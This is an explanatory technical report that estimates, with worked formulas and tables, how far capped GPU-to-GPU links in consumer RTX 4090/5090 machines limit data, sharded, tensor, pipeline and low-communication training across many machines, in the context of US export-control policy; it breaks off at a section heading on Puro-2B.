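# Does capping the links between graphics cards in one machine limit training across many machines of consumer hardware?

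## What a link cap removes and how training is split across machines

Training a large language model takes more computation and memory than one graphics card can supply, so developers split the work across many cards, from a handful to tens of thousands. The cards have to exchange results throughout training. They do this over internal connections within a machine (a computer with one or more cards, called a node in technical literature) and over a network between machines.

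Nvidia builds its main data-centre cards with NVLink, a fast direct connection between cards. Its recent gaming cards have no NVLink, and the standard driver also stops them from reading and writing one another's memory over PCIe, the slot connection in ordinary computers. A link cap is a limit like this on how fast the cards in one machine exchange data. It slows a job that runs inside a single machine, but its effect on a job spread over many machines is less clear, because the network between machines is usually slower than the capped links inside them. Commodity Ethernet, the wired networking of offices and small server rooms, mostly moves between 0.1 and 3 gigabytes per second, and even capped gaming cards exchange data several times faster than that.

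The effect of capping the links between graphics cards in one machine depends on how the developer divides the training. Some divisions put far more traffic on these links than on the network between machines. If every link carried the same traffic, the cap would not matter, because the network would be the slowest link and would limit training speed. The cap can also slow data on its way out of the machine.

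The question matters for export policy because a link cap looks like a way to keep gaming cards good for games while making them poor for training large models. A game normally runs on one card and loses nothing if that card exchanges data slowly with a neighbour, whereas large-scale training depends on the exchange. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of advanced chips to train powerful models. Its example was similar to a link cap, but it would limit the traffic leaving a group of chips, and it concerned chips already under export control, not gaming cards in particular. *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), a reply from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, suggested hardware that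 needs remote approval once it forms part of a cluster of a certain size or interconnect speed. It also mentioned "cluster limiting in all GPUs", which could include gaming cards. The 2023 rule left certain high-end gaming chips outside the controls, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* records a duty to notify the government about a small number of them.

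### Three paths between two cards

Most training programs on Nvidia hardware leave the transfers to NCCL, the Nvidia Collective Communication Library, which picks a route based on the hardware it detects. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the routes in order of preference, based on the library's source code.

With NVLink, the software maps the memory of both cards into one address space, so threads running on one card can use ordinary load and store instructions to access memory on the other (*MCCL*, 2026). If one process controls both cards, the data goes directly to its destination. If each card has its own process, the data passes through one more buffer, but it still bypasses the computer's main processor.

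Without NVLink, NCCL can use peer-to-peer access over PCIe, in which one card still reads or writes the other's memory directly. The data travels from the first card's slot to the second's through a PCIe switch or the root complex (the part of the processor where the slots meet), without going through main memory.

When the driver blocks peer-to-peer access, the cards have to exchange data through main memory, which is called host staging. The first card's process copies the data into a shared region of memory, and the second card's process copies it out again, so every byte moves twice. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an account of training a two-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming cards, puts the ceiling for this route at half the speed of the slot and reports measurements close to it. On the machines in that paper, the delay before a transfer arrives also grew from 0.4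 to 14.3 microseconds, which matters most when messages are small and frequent.

The restriction on peer-to-peer access covers the RTX 4090 and the whole RTX 50 series. Early drivers wrongly reported that the 4090 supported it, and users found that Nvidia's own test programs failed. A reply in the forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box* relayed word from Nvidia's engineers that the card does not support peer-to-peer access and that later drivers would report this correctly. A reply in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* gives the same answer for the 50 series and lists the Quadro RTX workstation cards and the data-centre cards as the lines that do have support. The block appears to be in software, since Luo, Cui and colleagues got peer-to-peer access working on their 5090s with a modified version of Nvidia's open-source driver and some changes to the machines'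 settings. A buyer willing to run unsupported software can therefore remove this half of the cap, but no driver can add NVLink to a card that lacks it.

The table gives nominal speeds in one direction. Manufacturers often quote the sum of both directions, as with the 900 gigabytes per second quoted for NVLink on the H100 data-centre card. Network speeds are given in gigabits per second, and eight gigabits make a gigabyte.

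| Link | One-way speed (GB/s) | Multiple of 10 gigabit Ethernet |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 or H200 | 450 | 360 |
| NVLink, A100 | 300 | 240 |
| PCIe 5.0, peer-to-peer (RTX 5090, modified driver) | 64 | 51 |
| PCIe 5.0, host staging (RTX 5090, standard driver) | 32 | 26 |
| PCIe 4.0, peer-to-peer (RTX 4090, modified driver) | 32 | 26 |
| PCIe 4.0, host staging (RTX 4090, standard driver) | 16 | 13 |
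| 100 gigabit Ethernet | 12.5 | 10 |
| 25 gigabit Ethernet | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 gigabit Ethernet | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 gigabit Ethernet | 0.125 | 0.1 |

The host staging figure for the 4090 assumes the same halving as on the 5090. Real transfers are somewhat slower than all these figures. A contributor to the forum thread *Low P2P GPU bandwidth performance between GeForce GPUs* says a PCIe 4.0 slot reaches about 25 gigabytes per second in practice.

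Each card has its own slot, but all the cards in a machine usually share one network port. When eight cards send at once through a 10 gigabit port, each gets about 0.16 gigabytes per second, roughly a hundredth of what a capped 4090 can stage through main memory. The actual gap is a little smaller, because staged traffic from all the cards shares the same root complex and memory. A 100 gigabit port, at the top of the Ethernet range, is nearly as fast as a staged transfer between two 4090s, so the network may not be the slow part.

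Host staging is not always worse than direct transfer. In machines with two processors, direct transfers between cards on different processors often run badly, and NCCL may then route the data through main memory even though the cards allow peer-to-peer access, as Hu and colleagues point out. Luo, Cui and colleagues add that a cheap processor may handle heavy direct traffic among many cards so poorly that staging works better. How much the block slows training therefore depends partly on the rest of the computer.

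### How a limit inside the machine reaches the network

Data bound for another machine has to get from the card to the network adapter. The quickest way is GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access). According to Nvidia's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*, the card exposes windows of its memory as addresses on the PCIe bus, which other devices on the bus can read and write as they would main memory. A network adapter can therefore send data directly from one card's memory, and the adapter on the receiving machine can write it directly into another card's memory.

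The adapter accesses the card as a peer device, just as a neighbouring card would, so the peer-to-peer block also has consequences outside the machine. Luo, Cui and colleagues state that GPUDirect RDMA builds on peer-to-peer access. Nvidia's documentation lists GPUDirect RDMA for its Tesla and Quadro lines and does not mention GeForce, the gaming line. Peer-to-peer access alone is also not enough. After the *Puro-2B* team unlocked it on their 5090s, GPUDirect RDMA was still unavailable, and they had to alter a second piece of Nvidia's software to turn it on.

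Without the feature, the sending card copies outgoing data into main memory, and the adapter reads it from there and transmits it. The receiving adapter writes the data to main memory on the other machine, and the receiving card copies it from there. These copies use the same slots and memory as the staged traffic between the cards, so a capped machine may carry both at once.

On an ordinary network, the loss is small or nil. When an adapter has no RDMA capability, NCCL falls back on standard network sockets and places its buffers in main memory, as Hu and colleagues describe. It does so whatever graphics card is installed, so a data-centre card on plain 10 gigabit Ethernet sends its data through main memory just as a gaming card does. This route is also many times faster than the network connection itself.

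Among fast networks, GPUDirect RDMA works over InfiniBand, the specialised network of supercomputers and AI clusters, and over Ethernet equipment that supports RDMA, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 43. GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*. *Puro-2B* reports that enabling it on a 400 gigabit InfiniBand network more than doubled the speed of a joint operation across three machines. The block on peer-to-peer access therefore does the most harm to outgoing traffic for builders who have spent the most on their network.

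### What each way of dividing the work sends

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model's layers process a batch of text in sequence, each passing its output (the activations) to the next. A backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse to compute the gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to adjust each parameter. Developers often split the batch into micro-batches, process them in turn and add up their gradients, then adjust the parameters once.

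The first reason to divide a model across graphics cards is memory. Standard training needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, gradients and optimizer state (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE*). At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fills the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090, leaving no room for activations, and a model with eight billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes.

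In data parallelism, each replica, a complete copy of the model, trains on different data. The replicas combine their gradients once per step so that they all make the same adjustment. Plain data parallelism puts each replica on one card, but a replica can also be spread over several. The gradients are combined by an all-reduce, which sums a set of numbers over all participants and returns the result to each. For a model of seven billion parameters with 16-bit gradients, each replica has 14 gigabytes of numbers to sum. That amount depends on the size of the model and not on the amount of text, so a bigger batch allows more computing for the same traffic. Developers can enlarge the batch only so far, because very large batches make each piece of text less useful for learning.

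Engineers usually report all-reduce speed as bus bandwidth. They divide the size of the data by the time taken, then multiply by 2(n−1)/n for n participants, because each card passes on its share of the sums and then its share of the results. If eight cards all-reduce one gigabyte in a tenth of a second, the raw rate is 10 gigabytes per second and the bus bandwidth is 17.5. As a reply in *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* explains, the correction's only purpose is to make the figure comparable with the speed of the underlying links.

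Sharded data parallelism, also called ZeRO or FSDP, saves memory by splitting the stored model across the cards. Each card still computes every layer for its own data, so it must fetch the missing parameters from the other cards shortly before it needs them, and can discard them afterwards. Some versions split only the optimizer's records, which adds no communication, as *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) explains. Splitting the parameters always adds communication. In the full version (ZeRO-3), all the parameters cross the links in the forward pass and again in the backward pass of every micro-batch.

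Slow links make this time-consuming. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which DeepSpeed, a widely used implementation, spent about 70 per cent of its training time on communication on a server of consumer cards. Schultheis and Alistarh's program avoids some of this communication. The parameters have to pass through main memory anyway, so the program leaves a copy there, and the cards read that copy in later passes instead of collecting the pieces from one another again.

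Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. Each card or machine is a stage that holds some consecutive layers, receives activations from the previous stage, and sends its own to the next. In the backward pass, gradients with respect to those activations travel the other way. Parameters stay where they are, and the amount a stage sends doesn't depend on how many layers it holds. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens in a model whose activations are 4,096 numbers wide, about 34 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction. Unlike the gradient traffic in data parallelism, this traffic grows with the amount of text in the batch.

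The drawback is that stages sit idle some of the time. The last stage waits for the first micro-batch to reach it, and the first stage waits near the end of the forward pass for gradients to come back. With S equal stages and M micro-batches, the simplest schedules leave each stage idle for a fraction (S−1)/(M+S−1) of the time, or about 18 per cent for eight stages and 32 micro-batches. Using more micro-batches reduces the idle time, and better schedules can remove most of it.

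Tensor parallelism splits every layer across cards. Each card computes part of the layer's output, and the cards must combine the parts before continuing. The usual design needs four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each on as much data as one pipeline stage passes to the next. A 32-layer model therefore needs 128 all-reduces per micro-batch, whereas a pipeline boundary needs one transfer in each direction. The cards also have little other work to do while they wait. NVLink handles this traffic well, and developers with data-centre hardware normally keep tensor parallelism inside a machine and run data or pipeline parallelism between machines. A link cap restricts the links that carry the most demanding traffic in that arrangement. Luo, Cui and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism on their gaming cards, which they could do because their model was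 small.

The usual measure of how much this waiting slows training is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the arithmetic per second that goes into training the model divided by the card's peak arithmetic speed. A faster run can have a lower MFU if it uses lower precision. On four RTX 4090s, Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 5,200 tokens per second and 67 per cent MFU in 16-bit arithmetic. Switching most of the work to 8-bit arithmetic raised the speed by half, to 7,800 tokens per second, but lowered the MFU to 54 per cent, because the card's peak is higher in 8-bit.

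Those four cards had no peer-to-peer access, so the cap did not ruin training inside a single machine, but it did require different software. With NCCL's standard routines, the same 8-bit job managed only 4,300 tokens per second. Replacing those routines with the cards' built-in copying hardware raised this to 7,800. The same change made almost no difference on four L40S cards, a professional model that allows peer-to-peer access. Luo, Gao and colleagues got a similar result by dividing the work differently. Their pipeline system, which keeps the model in main memory, fine-tuned models on eight 4090s at no less than 76 per cent of the speed that existing systems reached on eight A800 data-centre cards. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model and needs far less computing than training one from scratch, but it puts much the same load on the links at each step.

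Low-communication training, best known from Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, is a variant of data parallelism in which each replica takes many steps alone before the replicas combine their changes to the model. The number of these inner steps, H, can be in the hundreds. The replicas exchange data once every H steps, instead of at every step as in ordinary data parallelism.

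## A worked example: 64 gaming cards in eight machines

Whether a link slows training depends on how long data takes to cross it and how long the cards compute in the meantime. This example uses eight machines, each with eight 24-gigabyte gaming cards of the RTX 4090 class, to train a model with eight billion parameters. The model's hidden size, or width, is 4,096, which is the number of values that represent each token as it moves from layer to layer. All results below are estimates from formulas that ignore start-up delays, uneven loads and breakdowns, so a real cluster would do somewhat worse.

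This example assumes that each card achieves 100 TFLOP/s (100 trillion floating-point operations per second) of useful training arithmetic, or 800 TFLOP/s per machine. That is realistic for work inside one machine, since Schultheis and Alistarh's 16-bit run on four RTX 4090s works out to about 109 TFLOP/s per card. Gradients take two bytes per parameter. For the capped link, the example uses a bus bandwidth of 14.75 gigabytes per second, which Luo, Cui and colleagues measured across eight RTX 5090s before unlocking peer-to-peer access. The 4090's slot is half as fast, so its bus bandwidth may be nearer 7 gigabytes per second, which would double every capped-link token threshold below.

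For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) gives the usual formula for the operations in a whole run as 6 × parameters × tokens. This leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add fairly little here. A model with eight billion parameters needs 48 billion operations per token, so a card processes about 2,080 tokens per second, a machine 16,700 and the cluster 133,000. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, the research group Epoch AI uses 20 training tokens per parameter, following the "Chinchilla" scaling law for balancing model size and data. At that ratio, the run has 160 billion tokens and takes 14 days if no card ever waits.

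### Data parallelism and the crossover between the links

Plain data parallelism is the simplest case. It requires every card to hold the whole model, and this model does not fit in 24 gigabytes, but the result does not depend on model size.

In a common form of all-reduce, n participants pass the data around a ring, and each sends 2(n−1)/n times the size of the data. The same factor is used to calculate bus bandwidth. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) uses this amount to compare ways of splitting a model. With eight participants and two-byte gradients, each participant sends 1.75 × 2 = 3.5 bytes per parameter. This approaches 4 bytes as the number of participants increases.

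The eight cards in a machine can first add up their gradients over the internal links, so that only the machine's total has to cross the network. Each machine then receives the total across all machines and distributes it to its eight cards. With eight machines of eight cards, each card sends 3.5 bytes per parameter over the internal links, and each machine sends the same amount through its network port. For this model, that is 28 gigabytes per step.

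Let P be the number of parameters, T the tokens that one machine processes per step, F the machine's arithmetic speed and B the speed of the link in bytes per second. Then:

computing time = 6 × P × T / F

transfer time = 3.5 × P / B

The two times are equal when T = 3.5 × F / (6 × B). P cancels because doubling the model's size doubles both the gradients to send and the arithmetic for each token.

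With F at 800 trillion and a 10 gigabit network carrying 1.25 gigabytes per second, T is about 373,000 tokens per machine per step. With fewer tokens, the exchange takes longer than the computing. For the capped internal link, which carries 14.75 gigabytes per second, the same formula gives about 32,000 tokens per machine, or roughly 4,000 per card. The batch must therefore be almost twelve times as large for the exchange over 10 gigabit Ethernet to take no longer than the computing as it must be for the capped link.

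With eight machines, the network stops being the slower link at 14.75 gigabytes per second per machine, or 118 gigabits per second. In a cluster of many machines, this threshold rises to about 135 gigabits per second, because network traffic approaches 4 bytes per parameter while traffic inside each machine stays at 3.5. If the capped link on a 4090 is half as fast, the threshold for eight machines falls to around 60 gigabits per second, which good Ethernet can provide.

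Below the crossover, the cap can still slow the exchange. If one ring runs through all 64 cards, every link works at the same time and the slowest determines the total time. If the software instead finishes the internal sums before it starts on the network, the two times add up. On 10 gigabit Ethernet, the exchange then takes 22.4 seconds on the network and 1.9 on the internal links, so even infinitely fast internal links would shorten it by only 8 per cent. At 100 gigabits, the network part falls to 2.2 seconds, and the internal links account for almost half of the total.

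At the threshold, where computing and exchanging gradients take equal time, cards that do one after the other still sit idle half the time. Software can overlap the two by sending one layer's gradients while the backward pass continues through the next. But when a machine adds up gradients over many micro-batches, the final sums exist only during the last backward pass, so little of the 22 seconds of traffic can overlap with computation. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that can also run the optimizer step while the next batch is under way. The paper cites earlier work in which models trained this way learned about as well per step, although each update arrives slightly late.

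With a batch of four million tokens, each of the eight machines gets 500,000 tokens and computes for 30 seconds. On 10 gigabit Ethernet, if communication doesn't overlap with computation, each step takes about 54 seconds and the 14-day run takes 25 days. Removing the cap would shorten that by less than one day.

### How many machines one batch can supply

Adding machines to a data-parallel cluster divides the same batch into smaller shares. Each machine computes for less time per step but still has to exchange gradients for the whole model. Eventually the exchange takes longer than the computing, and adding more machines speeds up training very little.

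Let G be the number of tokens in the whole batch and N the number of machines, so that T = G/N. If the network traffic is rounded up to 4 bytes per parameter, the limit is:

N = 1.5 × G × B / F

For four million tokens, that gives 9.4 machines at 10 gigabits and 94 at 100 gigabits. (Using the exact traffic of 4(N−1)/N bytes adds one machine to each result.) The example cluster of eight is therefore close to the limit for 10 gigabit Ethernet. The table lists the limits for other speeds, along with the transfer times and token thresholds for eight machines.

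| Link | Seconds to exchange 28 GB | Tokens per machine to match it | Machines that 4 million tokens can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit Ethernet | 224 | 3,730,000 | fewer than 2 |
| 10 gigabit Ethernet | 22.4 | 373,000 | 9 |
| 25 gigabit Ethernet | 9.0 | 149,000 | 23 |
| 100 gigabit Ethernet | 2.2 | 37,000 | 94 |
| Capped internal link | 1.9 | 32,000 | 126 |
| Internal link with peer-to-peer access | 1.0 | 17,000 | 234 |

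The last two rows treat the internal link as the only constraint, and the bottom row uses the 27.34 gigabytes per second that Luo, Cui and colleagues measured after changing the driver. Even with an unlimited network, the cap would dominate only above 126 machines, or about 1,000 cards. If the internal and network transfers run one after the other, the limit falls from 94 machines to about 54 at 100 gigabits but barely changes at 10 gigabits.

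Exchanging gradients sets a minimum training time that faster cards can't reduce. In a large cluster, each exchange of this model's gradients takes at least 25.6 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, and training on 160 billion tokens in batches of four million takes 40,000 steps. The run therefore takes at least about 12 days, however many machines join. Unlike the token threshold, this minimum depends on model size. For a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the text with the same batch size, it would be a hundred times as long, or more than three years.

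A larger batch would relax all of these limits. Epoch AI notes that GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, two large language models, used batches of four million tokens, so the example's batch is not unusually small. Developers don't make it ten or a hundred times larger because the extra text stops helping.

The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the model. Averaging over more text reduces the noise, but once the noise is small, more text improves the estimate little, and the model still makes only one adjustment per batch. With a fixed amount of training text, larger batches also mean fewer adjustments. The critical batch size is the size beyond which this reduction starts to hurt training. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that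 the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data, not with model size.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size for open OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. They took saved copies of each model from different points in its training and continued each copy with several batch sizes for two billion tokens. The critical batch size was the largest at which the loss, the model's prediction error, stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens, for both models. A batch that large would support about 39 of the example's machines at 10 gigabits per second. Early in training, though, the batch has to be much smaller, so exchanging gradients takes up a larger share of the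 time. With a batch of one million tokens, each of the eight machines would compute for 7.5 seconds and then exchange gradients for 22 seconds.

Schaipp asks a slightly different question, which is what batch size gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text. He fits the loss with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps, and finds that the best batch is 0.667 × D^0.566 for D training tokens. That is about 1.5 million tokens for the example's 160 billion and 4.1 million for a trillion. A law from Zhang and colleagues, which Epoch AI quotes as 17.75 × D^0.47, gives a critical size of 3.3 million for 160 billion tokens. A batch of four million tokens is therefore on the high side for a run of this length, though well below what Merrill and colleagues found tolerable in the later stages of training. Because these estimates differ by several times, the machine counts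 based on them do too.

A different optimizer could raise the limit much further. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, an Nvidia study, that the optimizers Muon and SOAP kept their quality at batches of up to 100 million tokens, where the standard AdamW got worse. At 10 gigabits, such a batch would be enough for about 234 of the example's machines. But the large-batch result comes mainly from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. In one of the models, six of 512 experts handle each token, so an average expert processes little more than 1 per cent of the batch. In an ordinary dense model, like the one in this example, every layer processes the whole batch. The shared layers of a mixture-of-experts model do too, so the finding is encouraging for dense models, but it doesn't settle how large their batches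 can get.

Low-communication training also raises the limit. If replicas take H inner steps between synchronisations, the average network traffic per step falls by a factor of H, and the formula becomes N = 1.5 × H × G × B / F. With H at 100, the limit rises from 9 machines to about 940 at 10 gigabits, and is 94 at 1 gigabit. These figures ignore any loss of quality from synchronising so rarely. They also assume that the replicas share four million tokens per inner step, which gives each of 940 machines about 4,300 tokens, or roughly one sequence for eight cards.

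The cap matters more in this case than in ordinary data parallelism. If each machine is one replica, its eight cards still have to combine their gradients at every inner step, so only the network traffic falls by a factor of H. On 10 gigabit Ethernet, the internal link becomes the slower of the two once H passes about 12. At four million tokens per step, the internal link limits the cluster to 126 machines, however large H is.

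### Memory for one replica

Before any of this can work, the eight-billion-parameter model has to fit in memory. Standard mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer needs 16 bytes for every parameter, as *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) explains. The working copy of the parameter takes two bytes and its gradient another two. The optimizer keeps a more precise copy of the parameter, a running average of past gradients and a running average of their squares, at four bytes each. For this model, the total is 128 gigabytes, more than five times the memory of one card.

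ZeRO splits these records across the cards in stages. The table shows what remains on each card in the example, before any activations.

| What the cards split | GB per card, split over 8 | GB per card, split over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 128 | 128 |
| Optimizer records | 44 | 33.5 |
| Optimizer records and gradients | 30 | 17.75 |
| Optimizer records, gradients and parameters | 16 | 2 |

Within one machine, only the full split fits into each card's 24 gigabytes, and it leaves eight for activations and working space. Splitting the optimizer records and gradients over all 64 cards would also fit, but the cards would have to combine gradients over a slow network after every micro-batch instead of once per step. This is because each card keeps only its own share of the gradients and discards the rest.

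A replica therefore has to span several cards, and the natural choice is to put one replica on each machine, so that the machines can run data parallelism among themselves. Each card holds an eighth of the gradients and exchanges that part with the matching cards in the other machines. The total for each machine is still 3.5 bytes per parameter, so the network threshold stays at 373,000 tokens per machine. Traffic inside the machine, however, depends heavily on how the eight cards divide the replica.

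### Sharded data parallelism over the capped link

Full sharding makes three transfers per micro-batch, two to collect parameters and one to send gradients to the cards they belong to. Each transfer moves seven eighths of the model at two bytes per parameter, so each card moves 3 × 1.75 = 5.25 bytes per parameter per micro-batch, or 42 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* gives the bus-bandwidth correction for collecting and scattering as (n−1)/n, half the factor for an all-reduce. If these operations reach the same 14.75 gigabytes per second, the transfers take about 2.8 seconds.

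With t tokens per card and f as the speed of one card, the computing takes 6 × P × t / f. The two times are equal when:

t = 5.25 × f / (6 × 14.75 billion) ≈ 5,900 tokens per card per micro-batch

With one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the transfers would take 1.4 times as long as the computing. Two sequences are enough for the computing to take longer than the transfers. They fit in memory if the card stores only the activations entering each layer and recomputes the rest in the backward pass. For 32 layers and 8,192 tokens, the stored activations take about 2.1 gigabytes. On a 4090 with half the internal speed, the threshold would be nearly 12,000 tokens, or three sequences.

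This formula doesn't include the network or H, so a machine with a 400-gigabit port, or one that synchronises with the others only once an hour, still has to move 42 gigabytes between its cards for every micro-batch.

Rajbhandari and colleagues put the traffic of full sharding at 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism for a step with one micro-batch. In the example, each card processes 62,500 tokens per step, or between seven and eight micro-batches of 8,192 tokens, and the parameters cross the links again in each one. The internal traffic is then more than eleven times that of plain data parallelism. Mehta describes accumulation over several micro-batches as dividing the communication by their number, which is true when every card keeps the whole model but not when cards discard the parameters after use.

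Spreading the shards over all 64 cards would move this traffic to the network. On 10 gigabit Ethernet, each card would need about 70,000 tokens per micro-batch for the network to keep up. The stored activations alone would take 18 gigabytes, leaving too little memory for the rest of the work. At 100 gigabits, 7,000 tokens would be enough, which is feasible. So a builder with ordinary Ethernet has good reason to shard only within each machine, even though the links there are capped.

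### Tensor parallelism over the capped link

Tensor parallelism uses the internal link much more heavily. According to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), each card sends a total of 8bsh(t−1)/t values per layer for every micro-batch, over four all-reduces. Here b is the number of sequences, s their length, h the hidden size and t the number of cards sharing each layer.

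For eight cards and two-byte values, it comes to 14h bytes per token per layer, or about 57 kilobytes. A standard layer has 12h² parameters, 4h² in the attention part and 8h² in the feed-forward part. At six operations per parameter, that is 72h² operations per token, of which each card does an eighth, 9h². A card therefore performs 9h/14 operations for every byte it sends, or about 2,600 at a width of 4,096. To sustain 100 TFLOP/s, it needs:

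100 trillion / 2,633 ≈ 38 gigabytes per second

The capped link provides 14.75 gigabytes per second, so communication takes about 2.6 times as long as computation. If the two barely overlap, the cards would spend only about 28 per cent of the time computing. With peer-to-peer access, communication would take about 1.4 times as long as computation. With an A100's NVLink connections, at a nominal 300 gigabytes per second, it would take about 0.13 times as long.

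The number of tokens cancels out of the calculation because a bigger batch increases computing and traffic in the same proportion. Larger batches therefore can't compensate for a slow network in tensor parallelism, as they can in data parallelism.

The figure of 38 gigabytes per second assumes the standard layer shape, which needs about 40 layers to reach eight billion parameters. The eight-billion-parameter dense model that Khona and colleagues trained has the same width but only 32 layers, with larger feed-forward parts. It needs about 31 gigabytes per second, still twice what the capped link can deliver. Recomputing activations to save memory raises the standard model's requirement to 57 gigabytes per second, because each layer then needs six all-reduces instead of four, according to Rajbhandari and colleagues.

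A wider model helps, because the operations per byte grow with the hidden size, h. On the capped link, computing and communication would take equal time at a hidden size of about 10,500, which means a much larger model than this one. Splitting a model this way between machines is likely to perform poorly even with good equipment. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two of Nvidia's DGX-2 servers, each card reached about 5 TFLOP/s, less than 5 per cent of its peak.

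### Pipeline parallelism and the square-cube law

In a pipeline, only b × s × h values cross a boundary per micro-batch in each direction. With two-byte values, that is 2h bytes per token, or about eight kilobytes.

If the eight cards in one machine form a pipeline, each holding an eighth of the model, each card does six billion operations per token and can process 16,700 tokens per second. At 8,192 bytes per token, each boundary between cards carries about 137 megabytes (1.1 gigabits) per second in each direction. Host staging on a 4090 moves data more than a hundred times faster, so the cap has almost no effect at this traffic level.

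The pipeline's idle time is also small here. Each machine processes 500,000 tokens per step, or about 122 sequences of 4,096 tokens. If the sequences enter the eight-stage pipeline one at a time, each stage is idle for 7/129 of the time, or about 5 per cent.

An ordinary network can also carry the 1.1 gigabits that a boundary needs. The documentation of Forgather, a program for training models on one or several machines, describes a run with Llama2-7B, a model of about seven billion parameters, on three cards in two machines linked by a 1 gigabit connection. The run used about 28 per cent of the connection and reached an MFU of about 40 per cent. If the activations took two bytes each, the formula above gives roughly 60 TFLOP/s per card for that traffic, which is believable for gaming cards. The same documentation advises against full sharding over Ethernet and calls for NVLink for tensor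 parallelism, which agrees with the estimates here.

The builder could instead make each machine one stage, with eight parallel pipelines running through all the machines. Cards with the same part of the model would then sit in the same machine, so the weight gradients would not cross the network. Combining them over the capped link would take only about a quarter of a second per step. However, the network port would have to carry activations and their gradients for all eight pipelines, about 17.5 gigabits per second out of each middle machine. A 10 gigabit port would limit the cluster to 57 per cent of its speed, while a 25 gigabit port would be enough. Unlike the exchange of weight gradients between replicas, this traffic doesn't set a minimum batch size, though each batch still needs enough micro-batches to keep the stages busy.

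Wider models make better use of a slow connection. A layer of width h performs 72h² operations per token and passes on 2h bytes, or 36h operations per byte. At a width of 4,096, a stage of five standard layers does about 737,000 operations for each byte it sends, about 280 times as many as a card under tensor parallelism. If the width doubles and the stage keeps its five layers, the arithmetic per token quadruples while the traffic per token doubles, so the connection needs to carry half as much per second, about 0.55 gigabits.

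Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law. In their simplified model, each stage multiplies n × n matrices, which takes time proportional to n³, and then sends a result with n² numbers, so larger models trained this way put less strain on the network. They say the law also applies to tensor parallelism, but that at 500 megabits per second tensor parallelism would be practical only for layers more than 65,000 units wide. Sharded data parallelism has no comparable advantage, because its traffic grows with the number of parameters.

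Memory limits how much small cards can benefit from wider layers. Doubling a layer's width quadruples its parameters, so five layers of twice the width would need about 64 gigabytes of training records and would not fit on a 24-gigabyte card. If each card instead holds about a billion parameters whatever the width, its arithmetic per token stays the same, but boundary traffic grows in proportion to h because the activations are wider. A model with 40 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 32 billion parameters and would fill 32 cards, or four machines. Each boundary would then carry about 2.2 gigabits per second in each direction. This is twice the traffic for a model four times the size, and 10 gigabit Ethernet can still handle it, but the bandwidth requirement has not fallen as the law alone would suggest.

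### Which link binds

The table compares the methods for the eight-billion-parameter model, with four million tokens and 30 seconds of computing per step. Each cell shows the link that takes longer and its estimated transfer time. "Cap" means the capped internal link. Transfers that take under 30 seconds can in principle overlap with computing, while longer ones slow the run regardless of the software. Sharding assumes micro-batches of 8,192 tokens per card. The first row is hypothetical because this model would not fit on one card, and the 400 gigabit column is faster than commodity Ethernet.

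| Method | 1 gigabit | 10 gigabit | 100 gigabit | 400 gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism on all cards | Network, 224 s | Network, 22 s | Network, 2.2 s | Cap, 1.9 s |
| Sharding inside machines, data parallelism between them | Network, 224 s | Both, 22 s | Cap, 22 s | Cap, 22 s |
| Tensor parallelism inside, data parallelism between | Network, 224 s | Cap, 77 s | Cap, 77 s | Cap, 77 s |
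| Pipeline inside, data parallelism between | Network, 224 s | Network, 22 s | Network, 2.2 s | Network, 0.6 s |
| Pipeline between machines, data parallelism inside | Network, 524 s | Network, 52 s | Network, 5.2 s | Network, 1.3 s |
| Sharding inside, 100 inner steps between synchronisations | Cap, 22 s | Cap, 22 s | Cap, 22 s | Cap, 22 s |
| Pipeline inside, 100 inner steps between synchronisations | Network, 2.2 s | Cap, 0.3 s | Cap, 0.3 s | Cap, 0.3 s |

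## Puro-2B: 96 RTX 5090 cards on a fast network

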